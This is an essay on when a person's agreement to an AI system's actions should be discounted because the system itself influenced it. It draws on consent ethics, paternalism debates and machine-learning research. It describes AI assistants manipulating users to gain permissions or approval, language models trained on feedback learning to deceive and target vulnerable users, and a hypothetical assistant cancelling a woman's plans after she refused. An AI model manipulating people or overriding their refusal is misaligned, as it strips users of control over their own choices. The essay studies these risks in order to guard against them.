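# Discounting consent that an AI system itself caused

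## The rule and the problem it answers

Discounting consent means giving a person's agreement less weight than usual, or none, because of how it came about. In medicine, for example, a patient's signature does not authorise an operation if the surgeon lied about the risks. AI systems raise a new form of this problem. An assistant that books travel or moves money for someone often needs that person's permission before it acts. It may also talk with the person every day, which gives it opportunities to influence them to agree. One safeguard is to count an agreement only if the person would have given it without the system's influence.

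### What consent does

Consent changes what one person may do to another. An intimate examination is ordinary care if the patient has agreed to it, but a serious wrong if the physician never asked. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, says that competent adults who consent permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Many philosophers call this effect moral "magic", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. But a person consents only to a particular act under a particular description, so agreeing to a blood test does not permit surgery.

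Valid consent is agreement that has this effect, and it has three usual conditions. The person must be competent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains as being able to make the particular decision. She must understand what she is authorising, and telling her the facts may not be enough. Many volunteers in drug trials don't grasp that they might receive a placebo, even after a plain explanation. She must also agree voluntarily, which rules out coercion, roughly a threat to make her seriously worse off unless she consents.

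How strictly these conditions apply depends on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent calls for more robust consent when the risk is high, when the decision shapes a person's life, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. A private conversation with an AI system that stands to gain from the person's answer resembles the last case.

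Manipulation falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. A manipulated person may be competent, know the relevant facts and face no threat. Even so, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). They agree far less about which kinds of influence are manipulative.

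The usual explanation appeals to autonomy, a person's control over her own choices. Consent lets her decide what others may do to her, and if whoever needs her permission also steers her answer, she loses much of that control to them. Good intentions do not obviously fix this. Philosophers still argue over whether nudges (subtle changes in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better) are wrongfully manipulative, despite their benefits. Autonomy does not explain every case, however. A man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner arguably supports her autonomy, but it still seems that he should have looked for an honest way first.

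### A month of conversation

Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to run her calendar, bookings and payments. She climbs alone in winter, and she is thinking of putting most of her savings into a friend's restaurant. The assistant's developer built it to protect users' welfare. It asks her for a standing permission to block any plan it rates as too risky, by cancelling the booking or holding back the payment. She refuses. They talk most evenings over the next month. The assistant passes on accurate accident figures, praises her when she stays at home, and keeps bringing up decisions she has regretted. When it asks again, she sincerely agrees.

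Cancelling the trips without her permission would wrong her, even if it kept her safe. The difficulty is whether her agreement makes cancelling them acceptable. She is competent, she knows what blocking involves, and nobody has threatened her. Her agreement might well pass an ordinary check of the three conditions, even though the AI system spent a month trying to get it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well, but training has taught the assistant that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. It supports her unhealthy eating, and in the end she is content, though the Alice who made the request might have found this outcome horrifying. Alice is influenced towards risk and the woman away from it, but in both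 cases the later self approves of the change that produced her. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) calls the general pattern "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants over a long interaction, and the system then appears only to serve her wishes.

Some people do hand this kind of authority to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that some users treated it as a superior and asked its permission for basic decisions, including financial ones. The paper does not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which they cede authority. So handing over control is not by itself a reason to reject the woman's agreement, which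 is suspect because of how it came about.

### Why a system has a reason to produce approval

The problem can arise even if the assistant has no wish to manipulate anyone. Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which gives the system a numerical reward for its behaviour and strengthens whatever raised the reward. When the reward comes from people's ratings, Ward, Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to two facts. A person has to see the system's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can affect the person, and a person influenced in the right way gives a better rating. The reward does not distinguish approval the system earned by good work from approval it got by influencing the rater.

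In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues (2021) give a way to spot such situations from a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to more reward. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of causes leads from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. The woman's assistant fits this pattern because its conversation affects her answer, her answer determines whether it may block her plans, and blocking them raises its score for protecting her. A developer who forbids the assistant to act without her permission puts her agreement on that path, so a requirement meant to protect her makes her answer worth influencing. The diagram shows only that the incentive can arise, not how strong it is.

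In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the system's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. Over three or more steps, the policy that earns the most reward is therefore to convert him. A month of evenings is long enough for later approval to outweigh an early refusal in the same way.

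Experiments have produced the behaviour as well as the incentive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes further training a small, already safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one setting, the users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and tended to rate the conversation well if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences. In another, where only 2% of users were open to manipulation, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated and the researchers had designed the feedback to be exploitable, the results show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice.

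Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects. This may reflect a weakness of short-term ratings or a lasting human wish to defer, and the data don't show which. It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of flattery and easy agreement grow stronger after training on human preferences, but that most of the evidence is observational and does not isolate the cause.

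The woman may not be able to tell whether the assistant swayed her. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 2,012 participants, in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. Warning labels lowered the persuasion rate by 5.7 percentage points to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Picking a product is a much smaller matter than giving up control of one's plans, and the studies did not follow anyone through a month of conversation. Still, if people fail to notice influence on a purchase, the woman's sincere belief that she made up her own mind is weak evidence that she did.

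### Stating the rule

The rule therefore depends on a counterfactual rather than on what she reports. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as "She would have refused if the assistant had not worked on her." Anyone judging her agreement compares it with a baseline, the situation without the system's influence. Some baseline is unavoidable because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, to call a person influenced one must answer the question "relative to what?" A preference here means what a person favours when she compares one outcome with another. The rule concerns the woman's answer, whether the assistant changed her preferences or only her beliefs about avalanches.

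With those terms in hand, the discounting rule is:

> An agreement to a system's act counts only if the person actually gave it and would also have given it in the baseline.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Someone too confused to understand the request might agree whether or not the system influenced her, and her agreement would still be invalid. The rule adds this condition to the three ordinary ones.

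| Her actual answer | Her answer in the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agreement counts, if it also meets the ordinary conditions |
| Yes | No | Discount the agreement |
| No | Yes | No permission |
| No | No | No permission |

The rule can discount consent that a person has actually given, but it can never substitute for that consent. If the woman still says no at the end of the month, the assistant may not block her plans, even if an uninfluenced version of her would have said yes.

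Under the discounting rule, a hypothetical answer can remove a permission but never create one. In its better-known use, hypothetical consent does create permission. When an unconscious patient needs emergency treatment, doctors often justify it by saying that she would have consented had she been able to decide. Some ethicists object to relying on such presumed consent even when no actual answer can be obtained, and call it a fiction.

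Refusals get this protection because a person's refusal of an intervention in their body is often binding even when they could not have given valid consent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent adult who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, when there is no time left to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, but current medical practice still forbids strapping him to the bed. The same entry discusses a future case in which patients refuse treatments that a reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. If predicted consent could override an actual refusal, an assistant with a good enough model of the woman could skip asking her.

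The rule could also be misread in a way that makes it impossible to satisfy. Every request for permission causes the answer in one sense, because nobody can answer a question that was never asked. If the baseline left out the assistant's question along with everything else, the woman would have given no answer, and no agreement that a system asked for could ever count. But a patient can validly agree to an examination that the physician suggested. So the baseline has to include the question, and the comparison is with how the woman would have answered it. The rule is directed at causing her to give a particular answer, and merely asking her doesn't undermine consent. It is harder to decide which of the assistant's other contributions, such as the accident figures, the baseline should include.

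Two tests follow from this. The counterfactual test, which applies the rule directly, is whether the person would still have agreed in the baseline. The bypassing test is whether the influence worked by going around or impairing the person's reasoning. This second test is close to a common definition of manipulation, found for instance in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

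### Where the rule comes from

Researchers seldom propose the rule in this form, which combines the ethics of consent with machine learning proposals about what to reward. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends content and is rewarded for clicks. It can earn more reward by making users emotional, since emotional users may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, before earlier posts changed her opinions. One way to get such predictions is to train the model on how each post would do if the system offered it alone. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea by computing reward as if preferences were what they would have been under a default action. Ward and colleagues describe the resulting signal as the feedback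 of a hypothetical, uninfluenced user.

These proposals substitute a hypothetical answer for an actual one, which the discounting rule forbids. The substitution is reasonable in training, because a reward signal shapes the system's later behaviour but doesn't authorise anything, and the user can still close the page. But when someone acts on a permission, they act against the woman's wishes if the prediction is wrong or she has changed her mind. Applying the idea to permissions therefore requires an actual yes, a requirement that comes from the ethics of consent.

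One objection to the machine learning proposals also applies here. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that those proposals ignore what people want their own preferences to be. If the woman had started using the assistant to become more cautious, the month of conversation would have been the service she asked for, but her agreement could still fail the counterfactual test.

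## Approval given after the fact

A person can agree to an act before it happens, while it is going on, or once it is over. The woman with the AI assistant agreed before it blocked anything, so the blocking did not produce her answer. Suppose instead that she refuses, and the assistant cancels her climbs anyway from December to March. She spends her weekends at home, loses touch with her climbing partners and takes up other things. In the end she says she is glad the assistant did it. This is subsequent consent, which is approval given only after the act. The act itself can produce this approval, without any persuasion. Agreement given during a long intervention can partly result from the intervention too. If she agreed in February, two months of cancelled climbs could already have affected her answer.

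If consent given afterwards could justify an act, the assistant would not have to ask first, only to predict correctly that the person would later approve.

### Dworkin's wager and Carter's conditions

The idea comes from the debate about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's early 1970s essay *Paternalism* asked what limits a parent's power over a child. Children find it hard to put off a pleasure, so parents may restrict them and sometimes have a duty to. But Dworkin described the parent as making a "wager" that the child will later see the restrictions were wise. He called this future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, whether or not he welcomes it now. This consent limits a power that the parent already has because of the child's immaturity. For adults, Dworkin relied on other kinds of consent. Odysseus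 ordered his crew beforehand to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, and fully rational people might accept some restrictions as insurance against their own lapses.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on the suggestion. A paternalistic act, in her definition, is coercive interference done mainly for the subject's welfare. It seems to violate the subject's right to be left alone, but people can give up a right by consenting. She therefore made actual consent the foundation of a condition that she claimed was both necessary and sufficient to justify paternalism. A reply by Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduces the part about consent, which has two branches:

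- before the interference, the subject explicitly consents to it; or
- after the interference, the subject explicitly consents, or is disposed to consent either on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

The wording about being disposed to consent covers people who never actually approve. If a stranger drags a man off a bridge, the man may be furious until he learns that the bridge was about to collapse.

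Carter's early and detailed defence of subsequent consent also excluded some approvals. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Carter's article doesn't count later consent that the interference itself caused. This excludes approval won by brainwashing the subject, distorting what she wants or believes, or hiding relevant facts. Carter's earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), similarly excludes consent gained by "warping" the subject's preferences and consent that rests on missing information or a logical error.

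If the exclusion covers every approval that the interference helped to cause, it covers too much, because the man from the bridge is alive to approve only because someone stopped him. A narrower exclusion, limited to brainwashing, distortion and withheld information, may not cover the woman's winter at home, since the assistant told her no lies. Someone judging her approval would need to know whether three months without climbing distorted her preferences or merely changed them.

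### The replies, and Chwang's defence

Many critics objected that approval after the act comes too late to serve as consent. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) quotes Van De Veer, who thought that people keep a right until they give it up, and found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove an earlier right. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) collects similar arguments by Joel Feinberg, Tziporah Kasachkoff and John Kleinig. A right would protect its holder very little if everyone had to wait and see whether she would waive it. Someone who takes another person's property without asking has stolen it, and the owner's later approval does not turn the theft into borrowing. On this view, what people call subsequent consent is closer to forgiveness.

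In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak argues against Dworkin's wager using the example of Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds ice cream until he has eaten his vegetables. The father must decide what to do at dinner, before Billy has any later opinion. Billy may change his mind several times as he grows up, or a bus may kill him first, and neither would make the father's decision wrong. Husak adds that people don't consent to everything they come to welcome. A man whose wife leaves him may remarry more happily and decide that she did him a favour, but she still could not claim, when they divide their property, that he had consented to her leaving.

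Chwang replies that each of these problems also affects consent given beforehand, which everyone accepts as valid. He agrees that gratitude is not consent. If a prankster throws a bag into a river and a poisonous scorpion turns out to have been inside, the owner can be glad and still demand compensation. Chwang takes consenting to mean not minding, in the sense of giving up any such claim, and people can do that afterwards. For example, he had no wish for a graduate student to cite his draft paper, but when the student asked after citing it, he didn't mind.

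His answer about bad luck depends on distinguishing what actually happens from what the person acting could reasonably expect. If only the facts matter, prior consent is vulnerable too, because someone can trick a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed. If reasonable expectation matters, Billy's death changes nothing. He says critics mistakenly judge prior consent by expectations and subsequent consent by facts. Changes of mind also pose no special difficulty, since patients waver before operations, and a sober refusal can outweigh drunken consent given a day later.

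Chwang is less convincing about refusals. His critics describe a man who has sex with unwilling women because he expects them to approve afterwards. Chwang first suggests that if a woman really did not mind afterwards, the man was arguably permitted to go ahead, which many readers will take as a refutation of his view. He then grants that the man acts wrongly, and explains this by special rules for sex, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given earlier or later. But a competent patient's refusal of surgery carries similar weight, so sex is not the only exception. If refusals usually prevail, subsequent consent can make an act permissible only where the person had not refused, which covers the stranger on the bridge but not the woman.

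The comparison with prior consent also tends to hide a difference: if a reasonable expectation of later approval justifies interference, those who are best at changing minds have the best justification. To avoid this, Chwang needs an exclusion like Carter's. He says that brainwashing causes consent by skipping the person's rational processes, and that such consent has no force, whether it comes before or after the act. If the victim held an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion counts for more. This doesn't settle the case of children in a cult, who grew into their beliefs and never had an earlier opinion. For them he has to separate acceptable causes of approval from unacceptable ones, and he admits that he leaves the distinction "nebulous".

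A person's later opinion of an act may still determine whether similar acts are justified in future. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of John Stuart Mill, describes a case in which the man stopped at the bridge condemns the interference. Stopping him was still justified if nobody knew that he would object, but stopping him again would be wrong. Similarly, when the woman says in March that she is glad, her approval may not excuse the cancellation in December, but it could count as prior consent to one in April. The earlier cancellations may have caused that consent too. When a system acts repeatedly, agreement given before one act can be a product of earlier acts.

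### Rawls's imposed conversion

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999) gives the best-known warning against relying on later approval. Rawls allows others to act for people who cannot look after their own good, such as children or the seriously injured. They must be able to argue that the person will accept the decision once her rational powers develop or return, but her acceptance is not enough to justify it.

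Rawls imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Someone subjects both, against their wishes, to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view, and in time both sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls holds that the treatment is still impermissible. For paternalism to be justified, he also requires that the person's reason or will has evidently failed or is absent, and that the intervention follows the principles of justice and what is known of the person's more permanent aims and preferences. If these are unknown, it must follow an account of primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want. Without these requirements, paternalism would license "assaults on one's convictions and character" whenever they were likely to secure consent later.

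The example is powerful because each person ends up with the belief the other lost, and both approve. Under a rule that accepted their approval, the opposite conversion would have been equally acceptable. If the process had instead converted both people to a true or kinder creed, one might think the improvement justified it.

But the example combines several objectionable features: the two people refused, the process was not an argument, and nothing was wrong with their reasoning beforehand. If the refusals alone made the treatment wrong, Rawls's verdict would stand whatever caused the later approval. The example therefore supports discounting such approval but doesn't prove that its cause is the reason to do so. It also leaves open how to treat approval from someone who had no view beforehand, or who changed gradually without ever refusing.

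Rawls judges the conversion, not the permissions that the converts give afterwards. If a convert donates money to his new church, it seems reasonable to distrust his consent when the person who converted him asks for the money, but it would be odd to say that he can never validly consent to anything his new faith recommends. The discounting rule concerns agreements where the party that shaped the answer also wants to rely on it.

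In *Paternalistic Interventions*, Fernández Núñez (2025) keeps Rawls's first requirement, arguing that paternalism is justified only when the person's deliberation is flawed, and that not every flaw is serious enough. The woman's assistant rated her plans as too risky, but a taste for risk is not in itself a failure of reason. The fact that she was glad in March does not provide the missing justification.

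### Better off by whose judgement?

The problem also arises in public policy, where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a later defence of this standard, Sunstein asks whether the judgement that counts comes before the nudge or after it. Often the answer makes no difference, because people already wanted what the nudge helps them do. For example, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends him text reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packet finally get him to do it.

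Jonathan, by contrast, liked talking on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings made him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Thomas has no settled view about a risky operation. If his doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose without it, he goes ahead; if the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by having it, he declines. Sunstein argues that in such cases people will think themselves better off whichever way they were nudged. The standard still rules out nudges that leave people unhappy with the result, but it gives no basis for choosing between two nudges that would each create their own approval. To make that choice, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they decide actively. He also quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother, and concedes that approval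 created in this way may not be entirely comforting.

Larger changes raise the same difficulty. A transformative experience, such as falling in love for the first time, teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and can also change her core preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard gives no unique answer about whether to have such an experience, because people might be happy either way. They suggest that measures of welfare may settle the matter, though there are serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

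This is a problem of evidence as well as ethics. If the woman would be equally likely to approve whether the cancellations had helped or harmed her, her approval is not evidence of either. Training a system on people's final evaluations has the same problem.

Fabian and Dold (2022) object more strongly in *Agentic preferences*. They attribute to an earlier paper by Paul and Sunstein the view that a nudge is acceptable if people assent to it afterwards, and reply that this permits manipulation. One of their examples is a proposal to put smaller plates in cafeterias, to correct an illusion that makes people take too much food. Customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so the change may have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and we can't tell which from the customers' satisfaction. Fabian and Dold would rely on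 preferences that people form by making choices, noticing how the results feel and adjusting. By that measure, the woman's new caution looks weak, because each cancelled climb took away a chance to find out whether she still wanted to go.

Sunstein's standard was designed to assess welfare, and nudges leave people free to choose otherwise. Even if the standard worked perfectly, it would not show that the woman had permitted anyone to cancel her trips.

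### Education and medical treatment

These arguments may seem to prove too much. Schools give children many of the values they later use to judge their schooling, and some patients can approve of a treatment only because it worked. If approval counts for nothing whenever the act produced it, both practices might appear hard to justify.

Educating children can still be justified because the justification doesn't depend on their later approval. Husak thinks that Billy's father is justified because the interference is slight, health is clearly valuable, the method is likely to work, a small child judges such matters badly, and parents have special duties to their children. None of these reasons depends on what Billy will think at thirty. Similarly, Dworkin mentions an argument for compulsory schooling that appeals to goods anyone would need to pursue their own aims. Learning to read, for example,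 helps a child whether she keeps her parents' religion or later rejects it.

Rawls adds that methods of education must respect the same limits as paternalism, which gives some guidance about upbringing, where there is no earlier opinion to consult. Phipps-Morgan, following Feinberg, accepts that outside influences form everyone's early character. The child must, however, contribute more and more to her own development, and as an adult be able to examine her principles and change them. A cult that trains children never to question it fails this requirement, however grateful they are later. An ordinary school can meet it, though schools that discourage doubt come closer to the cult. The adult's approval is worth more if her education left her able to withhold it.

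In medicine, the important difference is between restoring someone's judgement and replacing it. Surgeons who operate on an unconscious patient cause her later approval, since without them she might never have woken up, but she judges the operation by the values she had before the accident. In a thesis on paternalism, Koenig (2012) similarly proposes that an intervention should aim to restore the mental capacity whose loss prompted it, so that the person can give valid consent afterwards. Even so, the emergency justified the operation when it took place, and the patient's later thanks are evidence that the surgeons judged her values correctly.

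Psychiatric treatment can be harder to classify. A drug might lift a patient's severe depression but also leave her less interested in the work that used to fill her life, and she might be glad she took it. The drug may have restored her judgement, if the depression had hidden what she cared about, or it may have changed what she cares about. Her approval would be the same either way, so a doctor would have to look at what she valued before the illness, and there may be little record of that.

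The argument does count against treating a competent patient who has refused. Suppose doctors give a blood transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness against her will, and she later leaves her faith and thanks them. Phipps-Morgan defends such a transfusion on the ground that a fully rational patient would choose to live. This defense appeals to hypothetical consent, which has to override her actual refusal. Her later thanks do not give the doctors permission for what they did. They may mean that she forgives the doctors and will not sue, and a court or a hospital could reasonably take that into account. If the doctors had also persuaded her to leave her faith during months of care, even her forgiveness would need scrutiny.

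## Choosing what to compare the agreement with

To apply the discounting rule, someone has to decide what "without the system's influence" means. The woman refused on the day she installed the assistant, before they had talked, and agreed a month later to let it block her risky plans. Anyone judging that agreement could compare it with the answer of:

- the woman before she first used the assistant;
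- the woman after the same month with the assistant inactive;
- the woman after the same month with a trusted default assistant in its place;
- the woman advised by a competent human;
- the woman given only the plain facts.

Each of these is a possible baseline, and each includes the request for permission.

### The person before first use

The answer she gave at the start is on record, so nobody has to simulate a month that never happened. The assistant also cannot have influenced what she thought before they first talked. Farquhar and colleagues accept a person's starting state as a rough substitute for a fuller baseline if designers can record it and expect it to change little.

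Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that this baseline treats any significant change in a person as harmful. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. During the woman's month, a climbing partner might have died in an avalanche, or the friend's restaurant might have started losing money. Either event could make her want the block, but a comparison with her first answer would still discount her agreement, so she could never validly change her mind about a permission she had once refused.

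The same baseline can be too lenient. Suppose a man grants the permission on the first day and would have withdrawn it after a week, but the assistant keeps talking him out of his doubts. His agreement passes because he also agreed at the start, even though he still agrees only because of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a related danger in training, which they call lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user wanted at the outset may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

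### The same month with the system inactive

Comparing the woman with how she would have been after a month without the assistant's help allows for ordinary change. The avalanche would have affected her in both cases, so the difference between them is due to the assistant. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers who try to prevent AI systems from having unwanted side effects often use this kind of baseline, penalising a system for departures from what would have happened if it had done nothing.

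The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues turns this idea into a definition. At each moment a person is in some cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over time she passes through a sequence of states, ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …). A policy π is a rule for choosing the system's actions, and the inaction policy π₀ always chooses to do nothing. The definitions are then:

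The natural reward evolution, P(ξ | π₀), is the probability distribution over the sequences of states ξ that the person might go through under the inaction policy π₀. A policy π influences the person if it gives a different distribution, so that P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀).

"Reward" here means the person's own evaluation of outcomes, which can change as her state changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that after a month without the assistant the woman would have had a 40% chance of wanting the block, and that the conversations raised it to 90%. The two distributions differ, so the assistant influenced her. It would also have influenced her if the chance had risen only to 41%, or if the change had been an accident. The definition also doesn't separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob and the conspiracy theories could equally describe a personal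 trainer system that nudges a tired user until he feels energetic, and that influence may seem welcome. The discounting rule is narrower, because it applies only where the influence changed the answer.

Doing nothing is hard to define. An assistant that ran her calendar and then did nothing for a month would miss her bookings, and that alone might put her off climbing. If she had never had the assistant, she might have used a competitor's, or spent the evenings talking to friends. Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain posts have the same difficulty, and have compared a platform's feed with posts in reverse chronological order, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform. Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy as a theoretical tool, and advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define.

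Natural drift, the way a person's preferences would have changed without the system, may also be harmful. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that a baseline of no intervention is appropriate for limiting manipulation but not enough when someone's current path includes serious harm, as with addiction or violence. A gambler who would have refused a spending limit if left alone may accept one after a month of using a good AI support system. Under this baseline, his agreement doesn't count because the system's help led to it.

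### A trusted default system

Another option is to leave the woman with an assistant and change only how it behaves. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice. Designers specify a default policy that they trust and work out how the person would have changed under it, which requires a good simulation of both. For the woman, the default might be an assistant that makes the bookings she asks for and hands every decision back to her. Comparing against this default isolates the effect of the praise and the reminders about past regrets, and leaves out the ordinary effects of having an assistant, such as planning trips more carefully. Kosoy proposed a similar reference point in 2021, an agent that always delegates to the human, although *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses it as a standard for a system's performance, not its influence.

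But the default influences people too. Farquhar and colleagues ran a simulation in which users became more interested in the topics a recommender showed them. Users' preferences drifted even when the recommender picked topics at random.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also used a random recommender. They wanted to know how a user's preferences would change if the user could see and process all existing content, instead of only the small selection a platform offers. No user can do that, so they used random recommendations, which at least remove the platform's own choices. They tried users' initial preferences as a second baseline and called it "very crude".

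Their simulation shows how much can depend on the baseline. They compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one that looked only one step ahead. The long-term recommender scored higher when measured by the preferences users had at the time (7.49 against 5.71). It scored lower when measured by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99) or by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations (−1.09 against 2.01). The researchers designed the simulated users so that shifting their preferences would benefit the recommender, so the figures don't show how often real recommenders behave this way.

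The point at which the default takes over also matters. Farquhar and colleagues' method, designed for training, restarts the comparison from the person's current state at each decision. Judging consent this way would be a mistake, because each evening's starting point would already include the effects of all the earlier evenings, so thirty small pushes could each pass. The woman's baseline has to begin before the first conversation and run for the whole month.

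Finally, somebody has to choose the default. If a developer can choose it, they could pick an assistant that nags its users, which would make the developer's own product look restrained by comparison.

### A competent human adviser

Kanwal and Tran think the right comparison depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but they suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. A tutor is supposed to change people, and a student whose interests had not changed after a year might reasonably complain. Similarly, one could compare the woman with someone who had discussed her plans with a mountain guide or a financial planner. People let such advisers persuade them and seldom think their consent is worth less as a result. A system that was as helpful as a good adviser would not lose the permission for that reason.

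But competent advisers disagree. A guide who has climbed for thirty years and a planner who has watched clients lose their savings might well leave her with different answers. Human advisers also flatter and frighten people, so the baseline needs one who does neither. We can't describe that adviser without already knowing which kinds of influence are acceptable.

The adviser's position also differs from the assistant's. The woman might see a guide twice, but she talked to the assistant most evenings for a month. The guide would also gain nothing from permission to block her plans. Even if he would have persuaded her too, the assistant's methods may have been worse than his.

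### The plain facts

In the last baseline, somebody gives the woman the accident figures, the terms of the restaurant investment and a description of what blocking involves, and she decides alone, without advice. This fits the ordinary practice of consent well. A physician has to tell a patient the risks of an operation, and nobody thinks the patient's answer is invalid because the information changed it. With the facts in the baseline, the assistant can't lose the woman's permission by telling her something true and relevant, as it can when the baseline is an inactive system.

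Someone with no stake in her answer should choose the facts. If the assistant chose them, the baseline would contain some of the influence it is supposed to exclude. Figures on winter deaths, for example, can be accurate and still leave out how many climbers come home, or what climbing adds to her life.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a large experiment with a baseline close to this one. Some of its 10,101 participants talked to a chatbot instructed to promote one side of a question, and others read static cards. The cards also favoured one side, and many presented opinions, such as analysts' arguments about an investment or reviews of a food supplement. The comparison therefore measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

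The chatbots shifted opinions more than the cards did on public policy and investments. On supplements, however, a chatbot that had not been told to use manipulative techniques was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards. A written baseline can therefore be more persuasive than the AI system it is compared with.

Much of a system's persuasive power may also come from facts. The same paper cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that chatbots persuaded people mainly by including many facts in their answers, and that personalisation and model size mattered less. If that is typical, using a baseline that includes the facts means accepting most of the system's influence. This is reasonable if the facts are true, relevant and balanced, but checking a month of private conversations for balance would be hard.

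### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Carroll and colleagues' definition counts any departure from the baseline as influence, however small. Kanwal and Tran propose a measure of its size, as part of a requirement that they call bounded influence. In their version, π₀ can be any reference policy, including inaction or a human tutor. The gap at time t is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the reference:

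> Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here θₜ is the person's preference state, E is an average over the ways things might go, and d is a measure of distance that suits how the preferences are represented. The system must keep the sum of the gaps within a budget B, and each single gap within a limit δ:

> Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose someone could score the woman's willingness to accept the block from 0 to 100 each week, with B set at 40 and δ at 20. All the figures are invented.

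| Week | With the assistant | System inactive | Gap | Human adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 27 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 34 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 26 | 24 | 41 | 9 |
| Sum of gaps | | | 48 | | 18 |

The assistant breaks both limits when compared with an inactive system but stays well within them when compared with a human adviser, although its conversations were the same in both comparisons.

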